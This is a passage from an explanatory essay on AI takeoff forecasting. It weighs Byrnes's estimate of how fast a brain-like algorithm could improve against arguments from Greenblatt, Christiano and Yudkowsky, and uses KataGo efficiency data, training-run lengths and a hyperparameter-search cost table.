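Byrnes's forecast depends on which of these factors applies. If the algorithm reaches a skilled human's level on his ten H100s, a factor of 30 means 300 chips, which a small company can rent. A factor of 38,000 means 380,000 chips for the same two weeks, and few organisations have that many. Better algorithms could reduce either number, but finding them takes research, and Byrnes says there will be little of it.

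KataGo is the best evidence on how much research that would be. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, published it in early 2019, a little over a year after AlphaZero. Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo, had used thousands of graphics processors for about two weeks. KataGo became stronger than ELF in 19 days on fewer than 30, and Wu estimated that it needed about 50 times less computation than comparable methods. In his tests, six of his techniques each cut the computation by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and together they cut it about ninefold.

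This result supports both sides. The first superhuman programs were at least 50 times less efficient than they needed to be, as Greenblatt would expect of early versions. But the inefficiency didn't delay superhuman play, because DeepMind could afford the chips. Most of the improvement also came from one main developer, not thousands of engineers. An early brain-like system that was similarly inefficient would need about 500 H100s instead of ten, which is still cheap by the standards of language models.

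Go is also an unusually easy subject for this kind of learning. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games a day, and every game ends with a clear result. Founding a company or doing research has none of these advantages, so a learner with the same ability to improve might take much longer to get through the human range.

### Arguments for a longer last stage

Greenblatt's main objection is that early versions of a new method are weak. An early brain-like system might need roughly 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at many specific tasks. Making it as efficient as the brain would take a while. He expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, on a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

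He adds that developers could make a brain-like learner useful earlier by giving it far more human text to imitate than any person ever reads. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with the learner's understanding by teaching it a language model's habits. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model trained on the same words becomes more likely to repeat them. Greenblatt answers that language models also learn general skills from imitation. For example, training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other things.

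Another commenter argues that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so the brain must consist of many innovations, perhaps 20, that were each useful on their own. Researchers might find a few, build something that is impressive but expensive or no smarter than an unskilled worker, and then spend years finding the rest. A third commenter replies that people copying a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Every earlier steam engine ran, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

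Byrnes gives Greenblatt and the second commenter much the same answer. He accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the bad versions won't do anything that language models can't already do, so the period he is estimating won't have begun.

This answer preserves the estimate, but it makes the length of the last stage depend partly on how good language models are when the new algorithm arrives. The better they are, the longer the new algorithm must improve before anyone calls it impressive, and the less improvement is left afterwards. The algorithm could improve steadily for ten years and still surprise everyone who compared it only with the best available system, although specialists who tested it on tasks where language models did badly would have had plenty of warning.

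### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

Much of this disagreement goes back to an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected sudden progress. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds to a 2018 essay in which Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world. Christiano's test for this view is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

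Christiano also has an explanation for the most famous counterexample, which is that humans went far beyond chimpanzees in a short evolutionary time, in what looks like a sudden jump. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful at science or industry, whereas engineers do aim for usefulness, so he expects the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly.

Yudkowsky disputes that similar technology gives similar results. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs does not have 95% of the ability. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He also notes that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance with only a small amount of innovation over existing AI technology.

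The methods described so far include examples of both patterns. The forget gate gave the LSTM the kind of jump Yudkowsky has in mind. State-space models made several such jumps in laboratory tests, but they entered commercial language models gradually, with state-space layers replacing attention layers a few at a time. Adding one missing part can greatly improve a method without making it better than its competitors, and Christiano's argument is mainly about the competitors.

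Byrnes concedes Christiano's point that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier, though he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that an idea can be valuable and perhaps simple and still take a long time to find. For example, a $1 million prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The difficulty of finding such ideas helps to explain why nobody has found the brain's algorithm, but we can infer little from it about how quickly the algorithm would work once found.

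A more basic objection is that there may be no breakthrough left to make. One commenter points out that several alternatives to the transformer, including xLSTM and Mamba, match it without clearly beating it, and suggests that they all share a limit that only scale can overcome. The commenter also cites Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Byrnes counters in the essay that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would run as a program that could do what the cortex does, and that existing simulations are unimpressive toys.

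### How long one run would take

Any timetable must be at least as long as the training run. In 2021 Byrnes started from Cotra's estimate that 30 years of human life takes 10²⁴ FLOP of computation. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. Ten times as much computation on the same equipment would take 140 days, so the learner would gain experience about 80 times faster than real time.

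That calculation assumes that chips can exchange data fast enough. A comparison by the research group AI Impacts suggested that the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite pass signals around as fast as a brain does, and even a system that matched the brain's speed would need 30 years to get through a 30-year education. Byrnes thinks this comparison is too pessimistic because it treats nearly every signal as travelling between chips, although most connections in the brain are short. He estimates that if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, the traffic between them would be about 1,000 times lower than the comparison implies. He adds that he is not an expert on parallel computing.

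His 2025 estimate of two weeks requires a speedup of about 500 times. In the footnote he assumes that a machine will learn at least 100 times faster than a person, but at 100 times, 20 years of learning would still take more than ten weeks. Part of the speedup could come from copies that learn in parallel. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the developers could then merge what they learned.

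The worst case is a learner that needs real-world experience in sequence. Suppose it has to handle objects and talk to people through a robot for 30,000 hours, and copies can't share the work. Each training run would then take almost three and a half years, however fast the chips are. Byrnes considers this very unlikely, because he expects videos, books and virtual environments to provide most of the training, with a little practice in the real world at the end.

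### A timetable for the tuning

These run lengths can go into the search formula from the section on tuning. If researchers can tune six settings one at a time, six rounds of 29 runs give them about a 74% chance of getting all six right. In the first scenario below, a run takes 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, that is about 29 days on 1,000 chips, so doing 29 runs at once takes 29,000 chips. The second scenario uses Byrnes's guess of two weeks on ten H100s per run, so 29 runs at once take 290 chips.

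| Settings that have to be right together | Runs | Batches of 29 | 10²⁴ FLOP per run, 29,000 chips | Byrnes's guess, 290 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 6 | 6 months | 12 weeks |
| Two of the six | 415 | 15 | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three of the six | 3,082 | 107 | 8.5 years | 4 years |
| All six | about 3 million | about 103,000 | about 8,000 years | about 4,000 years |

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP costs roughly $200,000. At that price, the 174 runs in the first scenario would cost about $116 million, and those in the second about $560,000. A start-up could afford the second search, and a large company could afford either.

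If all six settings interact, no small group can afford the search in either scenario. On Byrnes's guess, a company with a million H100s could finish it in about 14 months for nearly $10 billion, because the runs are independent and the company could do 100,000 at once. But it would be spending that money on an algorithm that had never worked. With 10²⁴ FLOP per run, the same chips would need more than 200 years.

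The table also leaves out the time people need to interpret each round and decide what to try next. If that took two weeks between rounds, it would add ten weeks to the top row and nearly double the shorter search.

Tuning a small version first would shorten the process. At a hundredth of full size, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take about seven hours on 1,000 chips, and six rounds of tuning would take less than two days. The final full-size run would then take up most of the first month. This is close to what Byrnes had in mind when he guessed that one or two full-length runs would be enough. Tuning this way works only if the best settings stay the same as the system grows, and researchers would have to develop new rules for keeping them the same if the algorithm didn't learn by gradient descent.

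Greenblatt's inefficient early version would lengthen the timetable much more. Each training run would use 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, or 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 50 times what GPT-4 used. One run would take more than nine months on 100,000 chips, and a round of 29 parallel runs would need 2.9 million chips. Developers would have to tune almost entirely on small models and accept mistakes like the one that left language models with the wrong balance of model size and training text for two years.

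### Which old delays could come back

The timetable assumes that researchers have a complete algorithm and only need to find its settings. Past delays also had other causes, some of which would not affect a new algorithm.

| Cause of past delays | Situation for a new algorithm |
|---|---|
| Slow computers | Mostly gone, unless the algorithm needs its own kind of chip |
| No general software for training | Gone for methods that use gradients |
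| Too little money | Gone once a result attracts investors |
| Scarce data | Gone if videos, books and simulations are enough |
| A missing part | Could recur |
| Bad starting weights | Could recur |
| No fast code for the method's main operation | Could recur |
| An established rival | Worse than before, because language models are so capable |

Earlier methods suggest roughly how long each of the three delays could last if it recurred, counting from when people were actively working on the problem. Two years passed between the LSTM paper and the first report on the forget gate. Deep networks attracted new interest in 2006, and Glorot and Bengio published their rule for setting initial weights four years later. State-space models beat transformers on long sequences in late 2021, and two years later Gu and Dao released fast code for a version that could select what to keep in memory.

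If a new algorithm had all three problems, researchers working at the old pace would take about eight years to solve them one after another, or four if they worked on all of them at once. Both figures are longer than Byrnes's "couple years", though the second is within his 2021 range of three to six. The work would probably take less time now, because faster chips let researchers test in an afternoon an idea that would have taken weeks in 2006, and AI agents can write much of the specialised code. But a brain-like algorithm might have more than one missing part, and nobody would know how many until the last one was in place.

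All three delays came before the method beat its best rivals at the task that mattered. If they recur, they will lengthen the period in which a brain-like algorithm looks like a curiosity, and Byrnes's estimate for the stage after it becomes impressive could still be right. That later stage would take longer if the algorithm needed a lot of computation, or experience that people can only collect slowly. Judging by the brain, a learner that already has the right settings probably needs neither.
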